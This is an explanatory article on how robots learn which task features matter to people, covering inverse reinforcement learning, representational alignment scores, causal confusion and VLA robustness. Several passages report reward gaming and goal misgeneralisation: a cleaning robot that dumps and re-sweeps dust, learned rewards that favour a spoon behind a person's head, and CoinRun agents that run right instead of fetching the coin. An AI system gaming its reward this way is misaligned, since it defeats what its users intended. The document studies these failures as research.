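# Asking people which task features matter before a robot learns the task

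## What a robot needs to know about a task

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. It could take the shortest path, over the keyboard, or a longer one around it. It could hold the mug level or let it tip, and lift it high or keep it close to the desktop. The laptop's owner has firm preferences among these options, but nobody has programmed them into the robot. Researchers study how robots can learn such preferences from what people demonstrate, correct or say. In one approach, the robot first finds out which aspects of the task matter to the person, and only then learns how to do the task.

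Versions of the mug example recur in this literature. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, by Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), the robot considers the efficiency of its movement, the mug's orientation and the distance from the user's possessions. The review covers more than 100 papers and traces many failures of robot learning to the robot and the person considering different aspects of a task.

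### States, features and rewards

A *state*, written s, describes the world at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the mug, the laptop and the table. A real robot never has the complete state, so it works from camera images, joint readings and estimates of where objects are. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states from the start of a movement to its end. A *demonstration* is an example of the task performed by a person, who often guides the robot's arm by hand. A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action in each situation, and a *reward function* scores states or trajectories by how well the task is going.

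A *feature* is a function that turns the state into a number describing one aspect of the task. The mug task needs at least three kinds of features.

One is a distance. If the gripper is at (x_g, y_g) on the horizontal plane and the laptop at (x_l, y_l), the horizontal distance between them is

d(s) = √((x_g − x_l)² + (y_g − y_l)²).

The formula leaves out height because coffee spilled from a mug half a metre above the keyboard could still land on it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) used a feature of this kind on a real robot arm. Its value is highest when the gripper is above the laptop and falls to its lowest at a horizontal distance of 0.3 metres.

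An orientation feature can project the cup's own "up" axis onto the vertical, giving 1 for an upright cup, 0 for a cup on its side and −1 for a cup upside down. Definitions vary, and the differences affect the robot's behaviour. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, measured the angle between the object's vertical axis and the world's, capped it at 45 degrees and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. A mug tilted 50 degrees therefore scores the same as one upside down, which is reasonable for coffee because it would spill out in either position.

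A contact relation is binary. The function c(s) is 1 when the cup stands on the table and 0 when it does not. Distances and angles change smoothly as the arm moves, but contact switches abruptly between 0 and 1.

An agent's *representation* of a task is the set of features through which it sees the task, though a learned vector of numbers can stand in for that set. People have representations of tasks too. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses "representational alignment" to mean the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

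To get from features to a reward, the usual step is a weighted sum. Add up each feature over all the states of a trajectory, collect the totals in a vector Φ(τ), and multiply each total by a weight:

R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) = Σ φ(s) over the states s in τ.

The vector θ holds the weights. A negative weight on nearness to the laptop and a positive one on uprightness describe an owner who dislikes spills. People find such weights hard to state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could write down a reward function for "driving well".

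### Getting the weights from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. It needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to their preferences, and the common one is the *noisily rational model*, in which people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)).

Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. People mostly do what they prefer, but they sometimes make mistakes. Some versions multiply the reward R by a factor β, which sets how closely choices follow the reward. The basic version fixes β at 1.

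Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to fit the weights under this model. Start with any θ. Compute the average feature totals in the demonstrations, then the average totals that the model predicts under the current θ. Move the weights by the difference:

θ ← θ + α (demonstrated average − predicted average),

where α is a small step size. When the two averages agree, stop.

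Suppose, for example, that only two routes exist, each ten time steps long, and the features are nearness to the laptop (1 above it, 0 at 0.3 metres or more), uprightness and contact with the table. The route over the laptop has feature totals of (4, 10, 2), and the detour has (0, 10, 2). With all weights at zero, each route has probability one half, so the predicted average is (2, 10, 2). The person demonstrates the detour, whose totals differ from the predicted average by (−2, 0, 0). With a step size of 0.5, the weight on nearness becomes −1, and the probability of the detour rises from 50 to about 98 per cent.

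The difference for tilt is zero because both routes keep the mug level, so the robot has learned nothing about tilt. If the comparison also included routes with a tipped mug, the same demonstration would raise the weight on uprightness, whether the person cared about tilt or just happened to hold the mug that way. Suppose a fourth feature, the curvature of the path, totals 4 on the detour and 0 on the straight route. Its weight would rise by exactly as much as the weight on nearness falls, and the robot would swerve even across an empty desk. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the same two rival readings of a single demonstration: the person always happened to keep the cup upright, or the person likes curved trajectories.

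This ambiguity has long been known in IRL. As Ziebart and colleagues noted, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrations' average feature values, they chose the one with no further preferences built in. This determines which distribution to use once the features are chosen, but not whether they are the right features.

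In *imitation learning*, the robot copies the person instead of inferring a reward. It fits a policy that predicts the person's action from the situation. This requires no theory of how people choose, but it can fail when the situation changes. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that replaying an expert's path on a highway would fail because the traffic is different each time. They compared imitation with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried reward. The imitation learner copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. IRL came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. The test favoured IRL somewhat, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the 64 region features, as IRL assumed.

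In the 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues give a more balanced account of the trade-off. Copying reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes and generalises poorly, while reward learning needs a model of human choice and a lot of data. Copying also depends on the robot's representation of the task. The person acts on one representation of the desk and the robot fits its policy to another. If the robot's representation lacks the laptop, copying more actions will not add it.

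### Features by hand, and features from raw data

For years engineers chose the features by hand. Abbeel and Ng gave a simulated car 15 features, covering the lane and the distance to the nearest car ahead or behind. With these features and two minutes of demonstrated driving per style, their algorithm reproduced five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Ziebart and colleagues used over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, and described each route by 22 counts covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the route with the shortest expected travel time.

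Short lists of this kind let a robot learn from little data, but they are never complete. None of the 22 counts represented traffic, weather or a street that a driver just disliked. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward equals the weighted features plus a leftover term, their guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest value of that term. A trivial omission therefore does little harm, but when a robot's list lacks the laptop, the leftover term contains most of what the owner cares about. Bobu and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn even when a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

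Writing the features is also laborious. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) lists examples from earlier work, including a table tennis system with a feature for the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow. Thinking of that feature required knowledge of table tennis.

In response, researchers developed *deep IRL*, in which a neural network learns the features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a network and kept Ziebart's objective. Training compares how often the demonstrator visited each state with how often the current model would, then passes the difference back through the network to adjust it. The older linear method is the special case of a network with a single linear output. Adding layers that process neighbouring cells of a map together let the network learn from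 raw input instead of precomputed spatial features, though only on small synthetic problems. Finn and colleagues applied the idea to a physical robot, which learned tasks such as placing a dish gently in a rack, with no hand-specified features in the cost function (a reward with the sign reversed).

The networks removed the engineer's list of features and the structure that the list had imposed, so Finn and colleagues had to add two constraints on the learned cost. When the cost function can take more forms, more functions fit the same demonstrations, and ruling out the wrong ones takes more varied data.

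The raw state makes this worse by describing the same facts several times. In Bobu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the fullest description of a seven-joint arm and two objects took 97 numbers: 7 joint angles, 27 coordinates and 63 entries of rotation matrices. Most of these follow from the joint angles. Networks trained on all 97 frequently picked up *spurious correlations*, links between an irrelevant aspect and good behaviour that hold in the training data but not in general. The researchers cut the input to 36 numbers and still had trouble training on positions and orientations together. Each network was learning a single feature, from data that people had supplied for that feature alone. So raw input can cause problems outside deep IRL too, even when features are taught separately.

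### Asking about the representation first

Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, proposed splitting the problem into two stages. The robot first asks the person for input about the representation itself. In their illustration, it learns about the distance to the laptop, the orientation of the cup and whether the cup is near the table. The result is what they call a *human-guided representation*, which the robot then uses to learn the reward or the policy from ordinary demonstrations or corrections. They hope this keeps the efficiency of a short feature list without requiring a designer to foresee every feature.

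Their main reason is that people give demonstrations to show how to do a task, and reveal what matters in it only by implication. When the owner guides the arm around the laptop, the movement reflects all of the owner's preferences, the compromises among them, and some accident. The robot has to work out from that one movement both which aspects matter and how to weigh them against each other. Bobu and colleagues had made a similar point in 2020, and added that a good demonstration avoids bad states. The gripper never hovers over the keyboard, so the robot gets no data from the region it should learn to avoid. Input about the feature alone can cover that region, for instance when a person starts with the gripper above the laptop and draws it away (a *feature trace*).

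The second reason is that features can be reused across tasks. A reward learned for one mug and one owner may be of little use elsewhere, but a function that computes distance to a laptop works just as well when the robot later carries a watering can. Bobu and Peng therefore want a representation that covers the range of tasks a person might ask for and doesn't depend on any one of them.

They also considered ways to get a representation that ask less of the end user, and found that these usually moved the work elsewhere. A designer can train a network on a stand-in task, such as predicting how the world will move next, and hope that useful features emerge, but the designer must invent good stand-in tasks. Training on many related tasks in advance reduces the data needed for a new one, but only if someone can say beforehand what the new tasks will be like.

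The 2022 paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. Some support for its premise is much older. In the grid experiment, Abbeel and Ng also ran a version in which the learner knew from the start which regions carried reward, though not how much, and it needed fewer demonstrations. Their theory points the same way. The number of demonstrations sufficient for a performance within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

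m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and γ is the discount on future reward. Going from 64 features to 6, with δ at 0.05, cuts this figure by a factor of about fifteen. It is a guarantee and probably a loose one; Ziebart and colleagues derived bounds on the error in the feature averages that grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. In both versions of the grid test, moreover, the features were exact and the knowledge of which ones counted was free.

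The 2024 review concluded that better structure in the representation always required more human effort. The robot's owner may also know that something about its movement is wrong but be unable to turn that into a feature. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues gave the example of comfort, which people might care about a great deal but have no idea how to teach.

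## What it means for a robot's representation to match a person's

In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues accept that a person and a robot at the same desk will never perceive it alike, but they ask that the two make sense of it in a similar way. They write o_R for the robot's observations over some stretch of time and o_H for the person's, both of the same sequence of states s. The robot condenses its observations into a representation φ_R(o_R), and the person condenses theirs into φ_H(o_H).

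The person's demonstrations and corrections depend on φ_H, but the robot interprets them as if they depended on φ_R. The review therefore sets the goal of finding the robot representation most similar to the person's:

φ_R* = arg max ψ(φ_R, φ_H).

Here ψ is a score for similarity, and "arg max" picks the φ_R with the highest score. The hard part is choosing ψ.

### Four requirements

The review derives ψ from four requirements. The first is that the representation should capture everything relevant to the task. In a textbook example that fails this requirement, a cleaning robot is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, so its best policy is to dump dust on the floor and sweep it up again. Its representation includes the dust collected but not the dust added or the rooms covered, so no choice of weights would produce the behaviour the owner wants.

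The representation should also leave out irrelevant features. A designer who is unsure which features matter can't fully satisfy both requirements, because each added feature reduces the chance of omitting something relevant but increases the chance of a spurious correlation.

Third, learning the representation should take little of the person's time and effort. A person with unlimited patience could demonstrate the task in every environment, and a large enough network could fit the data without further help. Fourth, people should be able to understand the representation, preferably before the robot starts work.

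### The formula, term by term

The review proposes this score:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R),

where the sum runs over all sequences of states.

For each sequence, φ_R(o_R) is a list of the robot's feature values. The matrix F holds fixed weights that combine these values into predictions of the person's features. The error for a sequence is the sum of the squared differences between these predictions and the person's actual values, and Σ adds up the errors over all sequences. The minimum over F selects the weights that give the lowest total error, so using different units or listing the robot's features in another order doesn't lower the score. The minus sign makes a lower error a higher score.

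In the last term, dim(Φ_R) is the number of features the robot uses, and λ is a penalty per feature that the designer sets. This term covers the second requirement. The error term covers the first and, because F is linear, the third. No term covers explainability. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes little extra work, because once the robot has a good F, it can show the person example situations labelled with its estimates of the person's own features. They add that the robot may still need a tool to turn those estimates into words or pictures.

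F is required to be linear to account for how hard it would be for the robot to learn. If F could be any function, raw camera images would have zero error whenever they contained enough information, because some function computes the distance to the laptop from the pixels. But the robot would have to learn that function from examples that a person labels, and a flexible function takes many labels to fit. The review cites theoretical results that relate a function's complexity to the data needed to learn it, and experimental work that treats linear maps as a reasonable proxy for simple ones.

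In the desk example, a robot that has the horizontal coordinates of the gripper and the laptop has enough information to compute the distance between them. But the calculation involves squares and a square root, so no weighted sum of the four coordinates equals the distance. If the distance is already a feature, the robot needs only one weight.

A linear F also fits the usual form of the reward. Suppose the person's reward is θ · φ_H and Fᵀφ_R equals φ_H exactly. Then

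θ · φ_H = θ · (Fᵀφ_R) = (Fθ) · φ_R,

so the robot can express any weighted sum of the person's features as a weighted sum of its own.

### Scoring three robots

Suppose a person cares about one feature, the distance from the gripper to the laptop, which has the values (0, 0.5, 1) in three situations at the desk.

Robot A measures the same distance in other units and gets (0, 1, 2). With F = 0.5, its predictions are exact. Robot B has one feature, whether the desk lamp is on, with values (1, 0, 1). Its best F is also 0.5, giving predictions of (0.5, 0, 0.5). Each is off by 0.5, so the error is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Robot C has ten features, one of which is the right distance. Its error is zero when F gives that feature a weight of 1 and the others 0.

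| Robot | Features | Error | ψ at λ = 0.1 | ψ at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right feature, other units | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| B: wrong feature | 1 | 0.75 | −0.85 | −0.76 |
| C: right feature and nine others | 10 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

At λ = 0.1, the robot that represents only the lamp ranks above the robot that represents the laptop and nine other things, but at λ = 0.01 the order is reversed. The switch comes at λ = 1/12, or about 0.083, and the formula doesn't determine which side of that value to choose. When Bobu and colleagues rescored earlier experiments with ψ, they set λ to 0.0001, which makes the total penalty for a thousand features 0.1.

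A given λ also means different things in different experiments, because the error grows with the number of situations but the penalty on features does not. If each of the three situations occurred a hundred times, Robot B's error would be 75, while Robot C would still be penalized for ten features. Changing the units of the person's features has a similar effect. An earlier measure, from Tucker, Zhou and Shah's *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (2022), avoids both problems. It is the average squared distance between two agents' encodings of the same input, divided by the average for randomly paired inputs.

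Another defect is easier to repair. Suppose a robot measures nearness to the laptop instead of distance, with values (1, 0.5, 0). Nearness is 1 minus distance, so it carries the same information. But F can rescale and mix features, not add a constant, so the best fit leaves an error of 1.2, which is worse than the lamp's. Giving the robot an extra feature that always equals 1 reduces the error to zero but adds a penalty of λ.

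### Four types of representation

The review sorts existing methods into four types. The first works directly on raw observations. The second uses a feature set, with a separate function for each aspect of the task. The third uses a learned embedding, a short vector inside a neural network, whose entries the network learns jointly. The fourth uses a graph, which stores things as nodes and relations as links, such as a mug "on top of" a table.

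| Type | Captures what is relevant | Leaves out the irrelevant | Easy to learn from people | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick it up | No, very large | Hard | No |
| Feature set | May lack features, but can grow | One dimension per feature | Easy if complete and small, hard if incomplete | Yes |
| Learned embedding | Depends on the training signal | Small by design | Easy if it holds the right information, hard if not | Perhaps to its designer |
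| Graph | May lack nodes or links | Links can grow with the square of the nodes | Easy if complete and small, hard if incomplete | Yes |

None of the four meets every requirement. A robot that uses raw observations can need thousands of demonstrations from the person for each task to perform well across varied conditions. Data that is easier to collect, such as online video, may not represent the robot's actual user, according to the review.

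An embedding is more likely to capture the right content when people supervise the representation directly, but this takes more effort from the user. The review is sceptical that the entries a network learns only from stand-in tasks correspond to human concepts, and it attributes most matches to spurious correlations.

Graphs are readable but laborious to build, because any pair of objects may need a link. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. One kind of graph breaks a task into a tree of steps, which may not contain enough information for the robot to recover if a step fails. The formula for ψ also requires a vector, so somebody has to encode a graph as numbers before it can be scored.

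### The measurements so far

The review collects three studies that measure something close to ψ. None of them includes graphs, so only argument supports the last row of the table.

The review reports that supervised embeddings in Tucker and colleagues' work were up to 60 per cent better aligned than raw observations. But they could compute the distance they used to measure alignment only when they had the partner's encodings as numbers, as they did for neural networks and for layouts they designed themselves. They wrote that measuring alignment this way was impossible with human partners.

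The second comparison draws on the 2022 experiments in which people taught a robot arm one feature at a time. Features taught by an expert on the real arm led to a third of the error of a network learning from raw observations. Features from novices or from a simulator were noisy, so the advantage shrank, and the error could be as large as with raw observations. The novices had a harder job because they moved a simulated arm with a mouse, while the competing network learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. The error in these experiments is also an error in the learned reward, so it mixes faulty features with faulty weights. The result supports the claim that badly learned features lose their advantage, which is weaker than the review's conclusion that misaligned structure hinders learning.

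The third study comes closest to ψ. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained embeddings by asking which two of three robot trajectories were most alike. They then froze each embedding, fitted a linear layer to predict the features that mattered, and measured the squared error on new trajectories. In the harder of two simulated environments, each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, and there were four true features: distance to the table, uprightness, distance to the laptop and distance to a person. With up to 1,000 answers from a simulated person, the similarity-trained embeddings predicted these features better than the alternatives. Embeddings trained on simulated people's preferences between trajectories were often worse than a network with random weights. The researchers suggest that such embeddings pick up features that correlate with the training data but don't matter in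 themselves. According to the review, similarity-trained embeddings also did badly when they had too little data.

Ten real users then gave 100 answers each in a version with two features. The resulting embedding predicted those features about twice as well as a random embedding. But the researchers had told the users what the two features were before the questions began, and they acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered'" the users' internal representation.

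### A representation nobody can observe

In all of these comparisons, φ_H is known because the researchers chose it. A robot in somebody's home would need the numerical value of φ_H(o_H) for every situation, which nobody can observe directly in a person. Bobu and colleagues list the lack of a practical solution to their formula as a limitation of the review.

One way to compare a robot's representation with a person's is to test whether each side can use the other's. Tucker and colleagues have one partner encode an input and the other classify it from the encoding alone, then swap the roles and average the two accuracies. This works with people, who can interpret a robot's encoding or draw one for it. The test misses differences in representation that don't affect classification.

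Another way is to ask people what looks similar. Cognitive scientists have long inferred mental representations from such judgments, as Muttenthaler and colleagues describe. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses them to compare vision networks with people. For people and for each network, the researchers tabulate how dissimilar every pair of images is. They then check whether the pairs fall in the same order in both tables, without fitting any parameters to the human data.

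This method repairs one fault of ψ when applied to the desk with plain differences as the dissimilarity. The person's distance values differ by 0.5 between neighbouring situations and by 1 between the first and the last. The robot that measures nearness gives the same differences. Robot B gives 1, 1 and 0, so the pair that differs most for the person differs least for the robot. Robot C's nine irrelevant features count against it without any λ, because they alter the differences and no F can remove them. But a robot with exactly the right features in badly matched units, say distance in millimetres and tilt from 0 to 1, would also look misaligned.

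The sum in ψ runs over all sequences of states, but an experiment can only sample them, so both methods can miss differences between the robot's representation and the person's. If the laptop stood at the left end of the desk in all three situations above, a robot that measured distance from the left edge would also get (0, 0.5, 1) and tie with the best possible one-feature robot. If a fourth situation is added in which the laptop has moved to the right and the gripper is above it, the person's value is 0 and the robot's is 1, and the error after refitting F is about 0.56.

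Extra features make an accidental fit easier. With only three situations, any three features can reproduce the person's values perfectly, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the other two. The lamp, the time and the room temperature could do this, and at λ = 0.1 they would score −0.3, well above Robot C.

Researchers who compare neural networks with people and brains have had the same difficulty. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that with few samples and many dimensions, similarity scores can be systematically biased and fitted models can inflate alignment. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that centred kernel alignment, a widely used measure that involves no fitting, can also show spurious similarity, depending on the ratio of features to samples.

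Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a linear fit can identify the right representation. They took 20 vision models and 4.5 million human answers to the question of which of three pictures is the odd one out, the same kind of question used in the SIRL study for trajectories. They first fitted a linear transformation to each model so that it predicted the human answers. Then they used one model at a time to generate artificial answers, as noisy as the real ones, and refitted all 20 models to these. If the method worked, the model that had generated the answers should have predicted them best.

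With a few thousand answers, the source was identified correctly less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The rate was still below half with 100,000 answers and below 80 per cent with 4.2 million. More flexible transformations predicted people's answers better but identified the source less accurately. The F in ψ is the same kind of fit, and the SIRL user study had 1,000 answers in total. The comparison is not exact, because a matrix for a vision model has far more entries than one for a handful of robot features. The finding probably matters more for large embeddings than for short feature sets.

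Avitan and Golan recommend, among other things, choosing test items on which the candidate models disagree. For the robot at the desk, that means moving the laptop. A related precaution is to fit the translation on one set of data and test it on another. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) builds a score on this idea. In its experiments, a simple classifier could read some features with over 90 per cent accuracy in one domain but under 20 per cent after transfer to another.

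The robotics paper *HARP-VLA* (2026) uses "human–robot alignment" to mean that paired videos of a person and a robot end up close together in the network's representation. This helps a robot learn from human video, but it does not establish which aspects of the task the person cares about.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does address what people care about, and distinguishes three faults in a feature set. It can lack relevant features, include irrelevant ones, or describe a feature at the wrong level of abstraction, as when the robot avoids laptops and the owner meant all electronics. ψ has a term for each of the first two. It detects the third only if the tested situations include some other device, such as a phone. The paper scores behaviour instead, with a normalised reward

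(R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst),

which is 1 for the best possible trajectory and 0 for the worst. This is closer to what an owner would notice. It requires knowing the true reward, however, and a low value does not reveal whether the features or the weights are at fault.

A closer match does not guarantee better behaviour. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a study of image models in which both the most and the least human-aligned models learned new tasks from few examples better than those in between. The evidence from robots is more encouraging. In the SIRL simulations, with 1,000 similarity answers, the embeddings that best predicted the true features also gave the most accurate predictions of new preferences. Bobu and colleagues found a much smaller gain with real users, and they attribute this partly to the difficulty of judging three-dimensional movements on a flat screen.

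## How a misaligned representation shows in a new environment

A robot with the wrong features can do its task well as long as nothing around it changes. Bobu and Peng list three kinds of change that can expose the fault. The physical constraints may differ, since breaking mugs while trying out new grips may be acceptable in a laboratory but not in a home. The layout or the objects may differ, as when the robot meets a mug shaped like an octopus. The user may also differ, as when the previous user wanted coffee quickly and the new one wants it without spills.

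The robot's behavior in a new environment depends on what is wrong with its features. The table below illustrates this with the mug task, where the robot's owner wants coffee kept away from electronics.

| Fault | New layout | New objects | New physical constraints | New user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: no distance to the laptop | Crosses the laptop's new place | Ignores a second laptop | Goes over the keyboard if a box blocks the usual detour | Cannot learn how much this user minds |
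| Irrelevant: distance to the table's edge | Avoids the edge wherever the laptop stands | Avoids the edge with no laptop there | Finds no good path if only the edge is free | Needs more demonstrations to discount the edge |
| Too narrow: laptops only | No error if only laptops move | Carries coffee over a phone | Goes over the phone if other routes close | No error if this user minds only laptops |
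| Too broad: any object | Swerves around books | Swerves more with each object | Finds no good path on a crowded desk | Treats laptops and books alike, whatever this user minds |
| Badly learned: distance accurate only near the laptop's old place | Misjudges the distance in a far corner | Misjudges a laptop of unusual shape | Misjudges it in unfamiliar arm positions | Applies any new weight to the same wrong number |

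If a feature is too narrow and covers only laptops, the error appears when the robot's route passes another device, such as a phone, but not when the laptop alone is moved. A missing feature and a badly learned one can also produce the same behavior, since either may lead the robot to carry coffee over a laptop that has moved. Bobu and Peng want robots to distinguish the two, because a badly learned feature needs more data while a missing one has to be added. They also describe *feature confusion*, in which a person's input concerns something the robot does not represent, but the robot's existing features explain the input anyway.

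### A laptop that always stands at the edge

Suppose the laptop is at the edge of the table throughout training, and the robot can take one of two paths. The safe path has a proximity of 0.1 to both the laptop and the edge, and the risky path has a proximity of 0.9 to both. The owner cares about the laptop, but the robot considers two possible rewards: "avoid the laptop", with a weight of −5 on proximity to the laptop, and "avoid the edge", with a weight of −5 on proximity to the edge.

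Both rewards give the safe path −0.5 and the risky path −4.5. Under the noisily rational model, the probability that the owner demonstrates the safe path is therefore the same for both:

P(safe) = e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−4.5)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4)) ≈ 0.982.

Ten safe demonstrations have a probability of about 0.83 under either reward, so if the robot starts with 50:50 odds between the two, the odds are still 50:50 after it sees them. Ten thousand safe demonstrations wouldn't change the odds either.

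Now somebody moves the laptop to the middle of the table. One path runs along the edge, with proximity 0.9 to the edge and 0.1 to the laptop. The other passes over the laptop, with the two values reversed. A robot that learned "avoid the laptop" takes the edge path with probability 0.982, and one that learned "avoid the edge" takes the path over the laptop with the same probability. Fitting the weights from zero by Ziebart's method does not help the robot choose, because it gives both features the same weight and makes the two paths equally likely.

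Suppose instead that the robot asks which feature matters, and people answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. The answer "the laptop" has probability 0.9 if the laptop matters and 0.1 if the edge does, so that answer moves the odds to 90:10.

A demonstration on the rearranged table would be even more informative. The edge path is about 55 times as likely under "avoid the laptop" as under "avoid the edge", which moves the odds to roughly 98:2. But someone would first have to think of moving the laptop. Asking the question also requires the robot to already have both features. If it has only the feature for distance to the edge, "avoid the edge" explains every demonstration and the robot has no reason to ask.

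### Causal confusion and reward misidentification

In imitation learning, this problem is called *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network trained without the dashboard in view learns to watch for pedestrians instead.

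Experiments on two control problems and three Atari games tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the number played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

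The paper also reproduces results from a realistic driving game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, with a wide spread in both figures. The environment changed only because the policy had taken over from the expert, and its mistakes led to situations that the expert had never been in.

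As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of the inputs, then searched for the right subset. They either ran the candidate policies and compared their rewards, or asked the expert which action to take in the states where the candidates disagreed most. They did not ask the expert which inputs mattered. On the control problems, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. The expert's answers also helped on those problems, but not in the Atari games.

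The method also needs inputs that each describe one aspect of the situation. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one control problem so that every number mixed several aspects, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. More recently, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer policies away from irrelevant cues. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a household example of the problem: a cup always stands beside a bowl during training, and the robot learns to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

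Learning a reward does not avoid the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that predict held-out preferences well but produce bad behaviour when a robot optimises them. They used three simulated tasks with known true rewards: reaching for a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of 52,326 pairs. They then trained a network to learn a reward from these comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward.

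| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success using learned reward | Success using true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor reinforcement learning could have produced the same failures. To check this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. In every task the worse policy scored higher, so the failures came from the learned reward rather than from poor optimisation. In feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, and the one trained on the true reward scored 124.

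Three of the faults in the first table appear in these experiments. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because joint speed, an irrelevant feature, had correlated slightly with reward in the training data. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance.

In the feeding task, the network had a relevant feature but learned the wrong relationship between that feature and reward. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network rewarded a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance. A spoon behind the person's head, where the distance was negative, therefore scored better than a spoon at the mouth. Removing irrelevant inputs did not fix this.

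The third fault was a missing feature. In a separate feeding experiment, the researchers left information about the food out of the inputs to the network that learned the reward, and success fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without this information, so the robot needed the feature to learn the reward but not to do the task.

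Adding data, enlarging the networks and removing irrelevant inputs did not solve the scratching task. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one feature indicating whether the robot had scratched successfully. This is good evidence for supplying high-level features directly, although this one came from the simulator, not a person.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Tien and colleagues point out that it can occur even when the true reward is available throughout training.

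### Large robot policies in rearranged scenes

Much current research uses *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually build them by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations. Nobody gives a VLA a list of features, so researchers change the scene and infer from its behaviour which features it relies on. Many researchers use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which leading VLAs succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

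*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while varying seven aspects of these tasks. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, fell from 97.1 per cent to 92.4 with a new background, 77.1 with a new layout, 59.7 with a moved camera and 37.2 when the arm started in a different position. Extra objects on the table made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target hurt performance much more.

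On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the old task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also found high success without instructions, and describes the objects from the training task as attractors that pull policies back to familiar behaviour. Newer models still succeed less often when the layout changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a success rate for ABot-M0 of 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and 79.08 per cent on the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus.

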